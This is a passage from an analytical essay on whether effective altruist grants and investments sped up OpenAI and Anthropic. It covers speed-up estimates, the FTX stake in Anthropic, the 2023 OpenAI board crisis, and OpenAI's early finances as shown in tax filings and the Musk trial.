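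Effective altruists first developed the reasoning about replacement with staff in mind. But 80,000 Hours had warned that the top candidate for a job is often much better than the next, and the critics say that people who worry about AGI are such candidates. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that Anthropic's staff take recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, more seriously than most researchers do. The participant thought this had helped Anthropic, which started far behind OpenAI and DeepMind, catch up with them and arguably overtake them.

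Greenblatt estimated that staff with such motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. In Ellen's 2023 thread, NickLaing said that if this was close to accurate, the OpenAI grant looked even worse. The estimate counts against the grant only to the extent that the grant attracted those staff. It counts more heavily against the movement as a whole, because effective altruists also encouraged people to work at the labs through conversations, events and job listings.

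The critics sometimes overstate that encouragement. Ellen wrote in 2025 that 80,000 Hours still recommended that engineers join Anthropic. A reader pointed out that the 80,000 Hours job board listed Anthropic positions only if they were at least vaguely related to safety. Ellen acknowledged the omission but replied that Anthropic could move people hired for safety work to capabilities or products.

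Anthropic's leaders have also played down the connection. Daniela Amodei said in an interview that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism", and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was not a theme there. Critics find this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's history and with Karnofsky's job there. But an employee could share the movement's fears without having come to Anthropic through it.

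Habryka also blamed some of the safety research itself. He guessed that work on reinforcement learning from human feedback had removed an obstacle to selling AI products, and so caused a huge increase in investment and potentially an arms race between Microsoft and Google. If the same researchers had done the same work with another funder's money, the effect would have been the same. A defender of the research would have to argue that other researchers would soon have found a way to make the models usable. That seems likely given how much money was at stake, though it might have taken them longer.

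The replacement argument is weakest against the charge that effective altruists gave AI labs legitimacy. Ellen, like Hoffman, thought the 2017 grant had lent OpenAI credibility, and he thought it had done so with safety researchers who were sceptical of the lab. If its premises hold, the argument would fully rebut only the complaint that the movement's money kept a lab alive or let it grow faster. Critics who make that complaint usually make several of the others too.

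### Whether someone else would have scaled language models

Ellen's essay of September 2025 is the most detailed history supporting the critics. He said it was not a balanced analysis, because Anthropic's staff already made the opposite case well. He argued that the researchers around Dario Amodei had been "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning, first by rapidly scaling up language models at OpenAI and then by founding a company that competed to build better ones. He also criticised Anthropic's lobbying, its military work and its choice of which risks to publicise. But he thought the scaling and the founding had each shortened timelines so much that nothing the group did later could make up for it.

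This history comes largely from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the models behind ChatGPT. Bill Gates was the last important sceptic at Microsoft about investing in OpenAI. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 and persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the most powerful chips available. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3, at a time when people considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually.

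Ellen said one of the team's reasons was that another company would soon have done the same. This is the replacement argument applied to research instead of money, and Ellen used Hao's reporting to dispute it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, could not persuade executives there to invest much more in large language models even after GPT-3 came out. Meta's leaders also turned down researchers' requests for more resources. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received $1 billion for such an expensive technology without a clear idea of its purpose. Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley, nobody else put unlimited sums into scaling before ChatGPT.

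This is better evidence than the critics usually offer, because it describes what particular companies did when they had the chance. It suggests that OpenAI's rivals would have taken longer, but not how much longer. Researchers at Google and Meta were already asking for the money, and falling chip prices would have made their requests easier to grant each year. But GPT-3 had prompted much of their interest. Geoffrey Irving, one advocate of scaling at DeepMind, had led safety research at OpenAI and brought a memo on scaling with him.

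Ellen guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. But he also noted that Sutskever officially directed the scaling and that Altman and others supported it, so Amodei's circle might have had replacements inside the company. He said only that it was "not implausible" that OpenAI would have given in to its financial difficulties without its EA funders, especially without the $30 million, which he believed had kept it afloat after Musk left.

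Hao's conclusion is compatible with Tallinn's claim, in his comments on the essay, that Anthropic could easily have raised its first money from venture capitalists. A venture firm might have paid $124 million for part of a company with famous founders in 2021 but refused to put billions into training larger models. The replacement argument could therefore hold for Anthropic's Series A but fail for its later growth, if the company needed early backers who would tolerate years of expensive research before it had a product.

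One commenter on the essay accepted that GPT-3 had "clearly accelerated timelines" and had brought no direct safety benefit, but still thought that the sooner it came out, the better. This argument relies on a hardware overhang, a stock of cheap, powerful chips that builds up while nobody uses them for advanced AI. If companies had discovered large language models ten years later, they could have scaled them up much faster, leaving people less time to adapt between the first impressive models and dangerous ones. Christiano similarly guessed that avoiding this overhang had done more good than all the extra safety work that slower AI progress would have allowed.

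Ellen replied that demand for AI also leads companies to build more and better chips, so scaling early can bring forward the hardware needed for the next step. He admitted that he did not know how to model this properly. The commenter thought there was still a trade-off, because earlier language models mean that advanced AI arrives sooner but develops more gradually. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the later improvement in chips happened because of AI, and how much would have come anyway from video games and other uses.

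Defenders of the labs cannot consistently use both the overhang argument and the inevitability argument. If other companies would have scaled language models at about the same time, OpenAI deserves no credit for avoiding an overhang. If OpenAI does deserve that credit, it brought scaling forward by years, and the defence depends on those years having been good for safety.

### Estimates of the speed-up

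The people who have offered numbers were often estimating different things.

| Source of the estimate | Supposed cause | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, July 2023 | People with EA-like motives working at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years |
| An angry reader of Habryka's messages | The rationality community and those close to it | About 5 years |
| A sceptical reader of the same messages | A ten-year head start for research aimed at AGI | Less than 4 years |
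| A commenter in mid-2023 | Anthropic's existence during the previous nine months | 3 to 5 months |
| Ellen, September 2025 | OpenAI's existence | At least a few years, for a product like ChatGPT |
| A LessWrong commenter, 2025 or later | The three labs continuing to work instead of stopping | 5 to 10 years |

All of these are guesses, and none isolates the effect of EA funding. The commenter who blamed Anthropic for three to five months of acceleration reasoned that without it, OpenAI could have left ChatGPT and GPT-4 as they were for longer. Once Anthropic offered a model that could take in much longer texts, OpenAI had to respond with something impressive, and each new feature pushed every competitor to find another. The estimate assumes that Anthropic would not have existed, so it doesn't measure what would have happened if Anthropic had existed but venture capitalists had owned it.

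The sceptical reader of Habryka's messages had understood him to mean a speed-up of perhaps more than a decade. Someone, apparently Habryka himself, replied that a decade on average was "quite extreme" and put the chance of a speed-up that large at about 3 percent. The sceptic also argued that starting early may not mean finishing much earlier, because chips keep getting cheaper and people who start later can catch up quickly.

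Suppose, using invented dates, that believers in AGI start work in 2010, spend ten years on the early steps and reach AGI in 2030. Without them, nobody starts until 2020, but with better chips the early steps take only three years. If the remaining work still takes ten, AGI arrives in 2033, so a ten-year head start brings it forward by only three years. The main uncertainty is what held back the early work. Latecomers can catch up fast if researchers were waiting for cheap computing power, but better hardware helps much less if the work required a series of discoveries, each depending on the one before. The sceptic thought progress so far looked mostly like the result of trying things on better hardware.

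Another participant thought five years seemed low and had heard people talk about 10 to 40. This person would still not have given up the whole history of LessWrong, including its work on explaining the alignment problem, to get five years back.

### Counting the benefits too

Effective altruists returned to that comparison in a 2026 thread about capacity-building, which means recruiting, training and supporting people to work on catastrophic risks. One participant suggested that, loosely speaking, the three labs resulted from this work. The participant argued that anyone who counts the labs should probably conclude that capacity-building has done far more harm than good so far, though it was not clear that they should be counted.

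The reply seems to have come from Habryka, since another participant attributed its reasoning to him. His remark about timelines had become the critics' best-known quotation, but he now considered the negative verdict plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who defines the movement's effects broadly enough to include the labs has to define its benefits just as broadly. In his view, the movement had become known for worrying about AI long before most people did and for acting out of altruism, and it was one of the few places people turned to for advice on what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the acceleration from all three labs.

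The participant who agreed with him went further, and suspected that the world would be worse off without the movement. It might have had somewhat more time, but people would have faced the risks "more blindly" and made less use of that time. In an older exchange, a commenter told a campaigner against the labs that campaigners often quote the heads of AI companies on the danger of AI, and that the public would find the warnings less credible if no such leaders admitted the danger.

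Counting both sides is fair, and the participants in the earlier argument about OpenAI had reached the same rule. But it evaluates the whole movement, which is a poor way to judge a particular grant or investment. LessWrong's essays and most alignment research did not require anyone to fund OpenAI or Anthropic. If the movement could have produced them without backing a lab, their value does not justify the backing. The public warnings of lab leaders are a better candidate for a benefit that could justify it, since they depend on people who worry about AI running important companies. But a defender still needs to show that the funding helped put those people there, and if the replacement argument is right, it did not.

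The benefits need testing as carefully as the harms. In Ellen's 2023 thread, one reader thought the OpenAI grant had already proved worthwhile because OpenAI had just promised 20 percent of its computing power to alignment over four years. Another objected that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's total grew 4.2-fold each year, as the computing power used for training had, that 20 percent would be about 0.06 percent of its 2027 total. Nobody in the exchange showed that the grant had led to the promise.

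Past acceleration may also be a poor guide to future decisions. The participant who sided with Habryka in 2026 argued that AI now attracts so much interest and so many resources from people who aren't worried about catastrophe that a few more recruits will speed it up much less than the early ones did. In the LessWrong discussion about Anthropic's staff, a critic of this view distinguished researchers who work out for themselves what advanced AI will look like from those who talk about AGI because it has become respectable. If the independent thinkers drive most of the progress, a movement that finds and trains them could still speed up AI considerably, however much money the industry has.

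Habryka thought that some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and that the bad kind undermines the good. He said he had no complete rule for telling them apart, but he offered a rough test. He was wary of programmes that lead people into positions where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or to gain power themselves, and he favoured those that put people in a position to help others understand what is happening. He did not apply the test to the old grants and investments, but a job at a leading lab would often fail it, regardless of who had funded the lab.

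## What the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis did to the argument

Anthropic lost its largest backer when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. A year later, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned and most of them lost their seats, including the director in the seat Karnofsky had once held. Both events are less clear tests of the replacement argument than people on either side have suggested. The bankruptcy seems to test whether a lab can replace a funder's money, and the board crisis whether a funder can buy influence over a lab.

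### Anthropic's money after FTX

Anthropic said its Series B raised $580 million, so the $500 million from FTX and Alameda was about 86 percent of the round. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported the round on 29 April. Some of the remaining $80 million came from Bankman-Fried's colleagues, so that money probably depended on FTX too. Anthropic named no venture capital firm among the investors.

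Within a year of the collapse, two of the world's largest companies had promised Anthropic many times what FTX had paid.

| Date | Investor | Paid at once | Promised for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (announced) | FTX and Alameda | $500 million | None |
| End of 2022 | Google | $300 million | None reported |
| September 2023 | Amazon | $1.25 billion | Up to $2.75 billion |
| October 2023 | Google | $500 million | Up to $1.5 billion |

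Google first invested in Anthropic at the end of 2022, within weeks of the FTX bankruptcy, according to Fortune (2023). Nobody reported the investment at the time, but Mollman (2023) described it the following February as buying roughly 10 percent of the company. Together, Google and Amazon paid about $2 billion upfront and offered up to $4.25 billion more. After 2022, then, Anthropic did not need Bankman-Fried or anyone like him to keep growing.

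Anthropic kept FTX's money after FTX collapsed. FTX had bought shares for $500 million, and its bankruptcy estate sold them to other investors instead of asking Anthropic for the money back. Anthropic therefore had the money it needed to hire staff and train models before Google invested. Google and Amazon bought into a company that FTX had already helped to build, so their investments are weak evidence that others would have replaced FTX's money. The collapse would have tested the replacement argument only if it had happened in March 2022, before the funding round, when it would have shown who else would pay and how long they took.

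Investors' interests had also changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and investors quickly became far keener on companies that could build something similar. Google may have been negotiating before then, but its later investment and Amazon's clearly came after this change, so they are weak evidence of who would have invested half a billion dollars in the spring of 2022.

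An EA Forum commenter cited a news report that valued Anthropic at $4 billion in the Series B, when FTX invested. If Google really got 10 percent for $300 million, it valued the company at about $3 billion, including its own money, and paid roughly a third less per share than FTX had. Both valuations are rough, and technology shares had fallen generally during 2022. Still, the comparison suggests that Anthropic could find a new backer quickly, but not necessarily on equally good terms. The first premise of the replacement argument requires both.

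Unlike FTX, the new investors also wanted a commercial relationship with Anthropic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023), Anthropic would move most of its software to Amazon's data centres and train its models on Amazon's own chips. Inquirer's *Amazon steps up AI race with up to $4-B deal* added that Amazon's customers would get early access to Anthropic's technology, and that either company could trigger the further $2.75 billion. Amazon received no seat on the board, but it was partly financing a customer, since Anthropic would spend much of the money on computing power.

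That kind of deal is open only to a lab that already has models worth selling and needs a very large amount of computing power. In May 2021 Anthropic was a few months old and met neither condition. Tallinn may still be right that venture capitalists would have funded the Series A, but Amazon's later $4 billion is not evidence for it.

When LessWrong readers discussed Amazon's investment in Anthropic, one worried that having a giant company as a major shareholder put a new kind of pressure on the lab. Another answered that Google already owned a large stake, so each company had less leverage because Anthropic could turn to the other for more money. This is a good point, and by late 2023 it applied just as much to sympathetic investors who wanted more safety research.

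### What effective altruists asked about the FTX stake

Four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Ofer (2022) asked on the EA Forum whether FTX and Alameda held more than half of the votes in Anthropic and, if so, who would get them. The post is titled *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, but its original title suggested that FTX might already control the company.

Commenters thought this extremely unlikely. At the reported $4 billion valuation, the whole Series B had bought only about 14 percent of Anthropic, and one commenter noted that FTX's shares might be non-voting, as they turned out to be. But the worry was reasonable. Anyone who funds a lab to keep its shares away from careless owners has to consider what will happen to those shares later, and a bankruptcy trustee's job is to get the most money for creditors.

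Two comments in the thread bear on the replacement argument, though both were about the bankruptcy. One commenter expected it to be "very hard" for the estate to get back anything like what FTX had paid. Another said the estate might try to undo the investment by arguing that FTX had overpaid while insolvent and had acted for "ideological reasons rather than business judgment". If that argument was right, other investors might have refused the price Bankman-Fried paid in the Series B, and without him Anthropic would have raised less money or given up more of the company for it.

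The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* described a later sale to 24 buyers. FTX had paid about $333 million for those shares, so the estate was getting more than two and a half times the purchase price. The commenter was therefore too pessimistic, and the shares were a good investment in hindsight. However, the sale does not show that other investors recognised this in April 2022. If well-informed people on the EA Forum still doubted in November that the stake was worth $500 million, some professional investors probably had doubts in the spring too.

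The sale also shows how short-lived displacement can be. ATIC Third International Investment, an Abu Dhabi investment company, bought $500 million of the shares. Jane Street, a trading firm, bought $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity were among the other buyers. CoinDesk's *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* dates the court filing to 22 March 2024, less than two years after Anthropic announced the Series B. If Bankman-Fried did any good by holding the shares in place of a less careful investor, he could do so only while he kept them. Because the shares carried no votes, holding them did not keep anyone else from controlling the company.

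FTX's stake in Anthropic came up again on the EA Forum when Amazon invested. In the comments on *Amazon to invest up to USD4 billion in Anthropic*, one reader calculated that paying $4 billion for a minority stake implied a value of at least $8 billion, so FTX's shares might be worth about twice what they had been in June. The reader hoped this would help repay FTX's customers, but later warned that the calculation was less simple than it had looked. This was because both Amazon and Google had bought convertible notes, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023). These are loans that turn into shares at the next funding round, and they need not set a value for the company when the investor signs.

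In both discussions, commenters treated Anthropic mainly as an asset and asked who would control it or how much it would sell for. They did not ask whether Bankman-Fried should have funded a new AI competitor. Pace, however, criticised FTX and Anthropic together in his message about the Lightcone offices.

Bankman-Fried's case is awkward for anyone who prefers "aligned" investors. By his own account he shared the movement's fears about AI, and he gave large sums to work on catastrophic risks. Yet US prosecutors alleged that the $500 million he invested in Anthropic came from FTX customers' deposits (Cryptonewz, 2023). An investor's views about AI are therefore a poor guide to how responsibly he will behave. The allegation also complicates the counterfactual, because without his customers' money Bankman-Fried might not have had $500 million to invest.

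For charities, FTX's collapse was a better test of replaceability, because the Future Fund's grants to EA causes ended with it. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, posting as albrgr (2024), wrote in a review of 2023 in *Open Philanthropy* that a "chaotic macro environment" had led the organization to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks. That expansion does not show how many of the projects that lost FTX's support found another donor, or how soon. Like OpenAI in 2017, these projects had no shares to sell to a company such as Google.

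### The attempt to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost the board chairmanship and resigned. The four directors behind the decision were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and both she and McCauley had ties to effective altruism.

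Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

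During the crisis, OpenAI's board also approached Anthropic about a merger. Anthropic declined, according to reports relayed by Cryptonewz. If it had accepted, Anthropic, which Tallinn and Moskovitz had backed as private investors, might have absorbed OpenAI, which Moskovitz's foundation had supported with a grant. Nobody who defended the investments or the grant seems to have predicted that this could happen, which suggests how hard it is to foresee what a board seat will be used for.

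At first some people thought the grant had paid off spectacularly. In the EA Forum thread that Remmelt Ellen had begun in July, one participant wrote that weekend of a "sense of doom" about the decision, and saw a substantial chance that it was a major blunder and a smaller chance that it was among the best ever. The other participant thought on 18 November that it still looked like a good bet, but worried that Altman and Brockman would either start a less careful lab or come back and remove the safety-minded directors. Within four days Microsoft had offered them a new lab, but they had instead returned to OpenAI and removed those directors.

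The influence may still have been real. OpenAI had six directors at the time, so a majority needed four votes, and Toner and McCauley supplied two of them. If the 2017 grant led to Toner's seat, as some LessWrong participants believe, it contributed to the board's most drastic decision. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not keep the organisation together afterwards.

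The directors' power failed because OpenAI's employees could leave as a group and Microsoft could pay them. This supports the replacement argument for 2023, when capital had become easy to obtain. A lab's staff, backed by a large company, could expect to continue their work even if the legal entity that employed them collapsed.

Microsoft, however, was an existing investor, not a new funder replacing a donor who had dropped out. It had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, supplied its computing power and stood to lose a great deal if the team broke up. Its offer is evidence of how far a major investor will go to protect a successful lab, but it reveals very little about who would have given $10 million a year to a small nonprofit in 2017. The offer also had value only because so many employees were willing to accept it. That week, staff were much harder to replace than money, which Greenblatt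 had argued was also true in OpenAI's earlier years.

The failed dismissal also makes the terms attached to replacement funding more important. Had the employees moved to Microsoft, they might have gone on building the same models at about the same speed, but without a nonprofit board above them. Microsoft would have been a nearly complete substitute for OpenAI in technical progress but a very poor one in governance, because OpenAI's structure was meant to ensure that its directors did not answer to investors.

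One LessWrong participant thought that the affair had also damaged the movement's reputation with OpenAI's leaders. This participant argued that Open Philanthropy was an EA organisation and had obtained a seat on the board, so the directors' actions reflected on everyone involved. Another doubted that OpenAI had chosen Karnofsky mainly because of his connection with effective altruism. But if the first participant is right, the seat had a drawback that nobody had considered in 2017, because using the influence once and losing made it harder for other people worried about AI to be heard.

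### Fowler's case against the grant

In May 2024, during discussion of OpenAI's practice of having departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, Fowler argued on LessWrong in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* that the 2017 grant had been a clear mistake. He thought OpenAI was failing to put safety ahead of building more powerful models, and that anyone should have expected this because companies and people rarely turn down great wealth and power. He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should be "allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future".

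Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied by quoting the grant's original explanation, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support*. The grant was meant to gain a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, not to make OpenAI faster. Showing that OpenAI was bad would therefore not show that the grant was bad, since a funder can reasonably pay for a seat at an organisation because it is dangerous.

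Fowler agreed about the purpose and gave more specific reasons. The seat seemed to have achieved little, since the board could not remove Altman. The grant had let OpenAI present itself as safer than it was, although he did not know how much this had mattered. Open Philanthropy's relationship with the lab had probably led people to take jobs there. The money had also gone directly to an organisation trying to build AGI. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, which he took as a sign that $30 million could have noticeably increased its research.

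He also listed other things the money could have bought. It could have funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that studied how to make advanced AI safe, for about a decade at its 2017 budget or about four years at its 2020 budget. It could have paid for a Super Bowl advertisement about AI safety three to five years in a row. The replacement argument strengthens this objection, because if OpenAI could easily have found $30 million elsewhere and a small safety organisation could not, the donor spent the money where it made less difference.

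Shlegeris disputed that the failure had been obvious beforehand. He pointed out that when the board dismissed Altman, bettors on prediction markets thought Altman might well not return, and in that case Fowler would presumably not have called the grant's effect on governance "underwhelming". Fowler moved slightly towards this view but was not persuaded. He answered that Open Philanthropy had a close relationship with OpenAI and knew far more than the average bettor.

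The markets are decent evidence that Altman's return was not inevitable, but they measured only whether he would return. A bet that he would stay away would have paid out if OpenAI's staff had remained, which would have been a real success for the board. It would also have paid out if he and most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, leaving the directors in charge of an organisation with few people in it. A high chance that the dismissal would hold therefore does not mean an equally high chance that the safety-minded directors would have kept control of the research.

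The odds as they looked in November 2023 do not settle what Open Philanthropy should have believed in March 2017. OpenAI was then still a nonprofit without investors, and Microsoft would not invest its first billion dollars for another two years. A donor could reasonably have expected a director to have more power than Toner and McCauley turned out to have. Hoffman objected within weeks of the grant, so some of the doubts already existed. But he mainly criticized the price of the seat and the signal the grant sent, and did not predict that employees and an investor would overrule the board.

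One participant in the thread thought, with little confidence, that the grant had probably done more harm than good, but said it had looked like a great decision beforehand. Another, who had argued publicly since 2018 against trying to influence the labs from inside, said the strategy had "failed in predictable ways" and that many of the people involved should lose their positions. A third still thought the attempt to work inside the labs looked pretty good.

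Another commenter asked why Fowler was focusing on the $30 million grant when large numbers of people had spent years working directly on OpenAI's models, which was surely worth far more to the company. The commenter also thought this work was somewhat riskier than paying for a partnership. They acknowledged that the two were related, because the grant came with a vague general endorsement of trying to influence OpenAI from inside. That connection limits how far the comparison can excuse the grant, because the grant may have led some of those people to work there.

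Another defender thought that paying $30 million for a board seat at the future leading lab still did not look like such a bad decision. The commenter argued that "losing the board seat" had destroyed the deal's value, and that the movement had done surprisingly little to keep the seat. About half the board seemed to care about AI safety at the start of 2023, the commenter wrote, and none of it did a year later.

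Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board because of a conflict of interest over his wife's role at Anthropic. This is uncomfortable for people who supported both labs, because the creation of Anthropic led to the loss of their most experienced director at OpenAI. Many safety-minded employees had gone to Anthropic too. Another participant called this evaporative cooling, in which the most worried people leave a group and those who remain are less worried on average, and thought it was the biggest thing that had gone wrong at OpenAI. It would help explain why the board found so few allies among the staff.

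Keeping more board seats might not have been enough. Even the commenter who regretted losing them wondered whether the position was hopeless once Altman could take the whole company elsewhere. If the employees would have followed him whoever sat on the board, an extra safety-minded director's vote would not have changed the outcome. The influence would probably have been better used before 2019, when OpenAI was deciding how to raise money from investors and how much control to give them.

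Wei Dai criticised how the influence was used. When someone asked Karnofsky in 2022 about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, he answered that he had not signed one and did not know whether OpenAI used them. Dai thought Karnofsky could have asked his contacts at the company, or asked the director with EA ties to look into it. Dai wrote that if the grant was a ticket to "play the inside game", "it was played terribly". He also blamed the grant for misleading people about how well OpenAI was likely to behave. The complaint about a missed opportunity is fair, though Karnofsky was no longer a director by then and had less power to demand an answer.

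Several participants wanted to know what Karnofsky had done on the board and what OpenAI would have done without him, but board meetings are private. Some suspected that former employees could not speak freely because of agreements they had signed. In the earlier EA Forum thread about the seat, a reader remembered Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, saying that it had led to positive changes which she could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement. This memory is second-hand, but it is a reason not to assume that the seat achieved nothing. The confidentiality also means that defenders of the seat are asking others to credit them with benefits they cannot check.

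### The defences that remained

After November 2023 it was much harder to defend the OpenAI grant by its results. The directors who were supposed to oversee safety had gone, and no one had publicly named an earlier decision that they had changed. The defense of the grant therefore depends more on the replacement argument. If the benefits were small, the grant can be excused only if the harm was small too. The main reason to think the harm was small is Moskovitz's claim that OpenAI would have started anyway and continued at about the same pace.

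But people more often responded to the board crisis by defending the grant as a reasonable bet that had gone badly than by switching from the influence defence to the replacement argument. In his replies to Fowler, Shlegeris relied on what the grant had been for and whether its failure had been foreseeable, without claiming that another donor would have paid. Moskovitz may have made his argument before the crisis. By 2025 Karnofsky was making a new influence case for Anthropic, based less on votes and more on setting an example for other companies.

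People who respond this way can at least claim an expected benefit, which they cannot do with the replacement argument. The board crisis weakened the case for funding OpenAI to gain influence, but it gave no new evidence about how hard the money would have been to replace in 2017, when the lab was small, had no investors and depended on gifts.

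## How much the money could have mattered

OpenAI's tax filings and testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it show that it was much shorter of money in 2017 and 2018 than Moskovitz's defence of the grant implies. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026 and made public much of what is known about OpenAI's early finances. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)), so the verdict didn't settle who would have paid for what.

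### The missing billion

Moskovitz thought OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the "up to $1B" that its original funders had promised. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", proposed announcing $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. In its court pleadings, OpenAI (2025) described the whole $1 billion as Musk's own pledge.

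Under questioning in court, Musk said he gave OpenAI $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visibly irritated on stand, Musk defends his financial commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He had claimed $100 million in a 2023 post. Before the trial, OpenAI put his gifts at less than $45 million and all other donors' gifts at more than $90 million. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page fit those figures.

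| Year | Contributions to the nonprofit | Spending by the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million |

Spending fell sharply in 2019 because OpenAI moved most of its work into the new capped-profit company. Over the four years, donors gave about $130.5 million, or 13 percent of the amount pledged. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore 3 percent of the pledge but 23 percent of the donations OpenAI received.

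Musk's promise to make up any shortfall did not last through the year of the grant. In late 2017 he and the other founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, in which he wanted majority ownership and initial control of the board, and OpenAI says he withheld funding during the talks. Altman testified that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped when he did not get his way (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Musk says he was losing trust in the team. On either account, his funding depended on his relationship with the other founders, which was breaking down within months of Open Philanthropy's grant, so it would have been a poor substitute for the grant.

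### How close OpenAI came to running out

Altman told the court that OpenAI was operating "on a shoestring" with "an extremely short runway of cash" after Musk stopped paying, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, since it made Musk look unreliable, but the balance sheet in OpenAI's 2018 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, supports his account. OpenAI began 2018 with $6.8 million in cash and savings and spent an average of $4.3 million a month that year, so the money in the bank would have lasted less than seven weeks. It also owed about $3 million to officers, directors or key employees.

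A donor had also pledged $20 million to OpenAI in 2017 and paid it in 2018, according to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, a supplement to the same return. Counting that pledge, OpenAI could have lasted about six months.

The filing does not name the donor. Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve, gave $20,008,279 in 2018, according to a court document described in PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*. Open Philanthropy also had $20 million of its grant left to pay after 2017, but in two instalments over two years. If Newell made the pledge, a donor with no known connection to effective altruism kept OpenAI running. If Open Philanthropy made it, the grant supplied 40 percent of OpenAI's donations in the year its finances were tightest.

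Even the first $10 million may have mattered. If Open Philanthropy paid it during 2017, then without it, and with nothing else changed, OpenAI would have ended the year $3.2 million short. At that year's rate of spending, it would have run out of cash in late November, while Musk was withholding his donations. In practice, OpenAI would have seen this coming and cut its spending, borrowed more or asked other donors sooner. But it would have had no money in the bank while negotiating with Musk, who wanted control.

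Musk testified that, as far as he knew, the end of his donations had never left OpenAI unable to cover a critical expense (The Verge's *Musk insists he wasn't kneecapping OpenAI*). That can be true even if OpenAI was badly short of money, because a lab can pay its rent and salaries on time and still be unable to run its most expensive experiments.

### Who else was willing to give

OpenAI found other donors. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations when Musk's money stopped. In an October 2022 message quoted in *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), Altman wrote that Hoffman had supported OpenAI "in a moment where no one else would". If that is accurate, OpenAI would have been in serious trouble without him.

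Brockman was more optimistic at the time. He emailed Musk on 31 January 2018 that he and Ilya Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had a very large appetite for investments (quoted in PC Gamer, *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'*). Three weeks later, OpenAI (2018) announced several new donors, including Newell and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and a significantly larger contribution from Hoffman.

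Jaan Tallinn was on the list too, so the common statement that he put no money into OpenAI is true only of investments. The Verge also names Bankman-Fried's Alameda Research among OpenAI's major donors, along with Good Ventures, Hoffman's foundation and Amazon's cloud computing business. Some of the people who might have replaced Moskovitz's money came from his own circle. If all of them had refused together because they feared AI, Hoffman and Newell would have had to give more, and nobody knows whether they would have.

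The best evidence on replacement is that OpenAI missed its fundraising target in 2018. It hoped to raise $100 million and, The Verge reports, raised just under $50 million. That matches the $49.9 million in the tax return, which includes $20 million pledged the year before, so new pledges in 2018 may have come to only about $30 million. An organisation that gets half of what it asks for has usually already approached the donors it knows. If one of them drops out, it has no declined offers to go back to. Taking $10 million away from OpenAI in 2018 would probably have left it with several million dollars less.

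Some of the gap would have closed, though, because Hoffman gave in response to need. He stepped in when OpenAI couldn't pay its staff, and he might have given more if the shortfall had been larger. OpenAI's missed target was for donations, whereas the "appetite for investments" that Brockman described may have been for shares, which OpenAI could not yet sell.

Moskovitz had proposed roughly that, an earlier turn to investors, as the most likely alternative to the grant. Vinod Khosla's experience suggests how it might have gone. His venture capital firm put $50 million into OpenAI at a $1 billion valuation. It was his largest initial bet in 40 years, by a factor of two, and he sent his own investors a letter of apology admitting how foolhardy it looked (Lichtenberg (2026), in *'He wanted to be CEO'*). Khosla said that Musk had held the team hostage over money and that "there was no other source".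 He also warned that he had not been privy to OpenAI's internal battles, and the story flatters him as the man who saw what others missed. Still, if a $50 million investment looked reckless after OpenAI had set up a company that could take it, OpenAI could not have counted on getting the same investment in 2017.

### An estimate of the added runway

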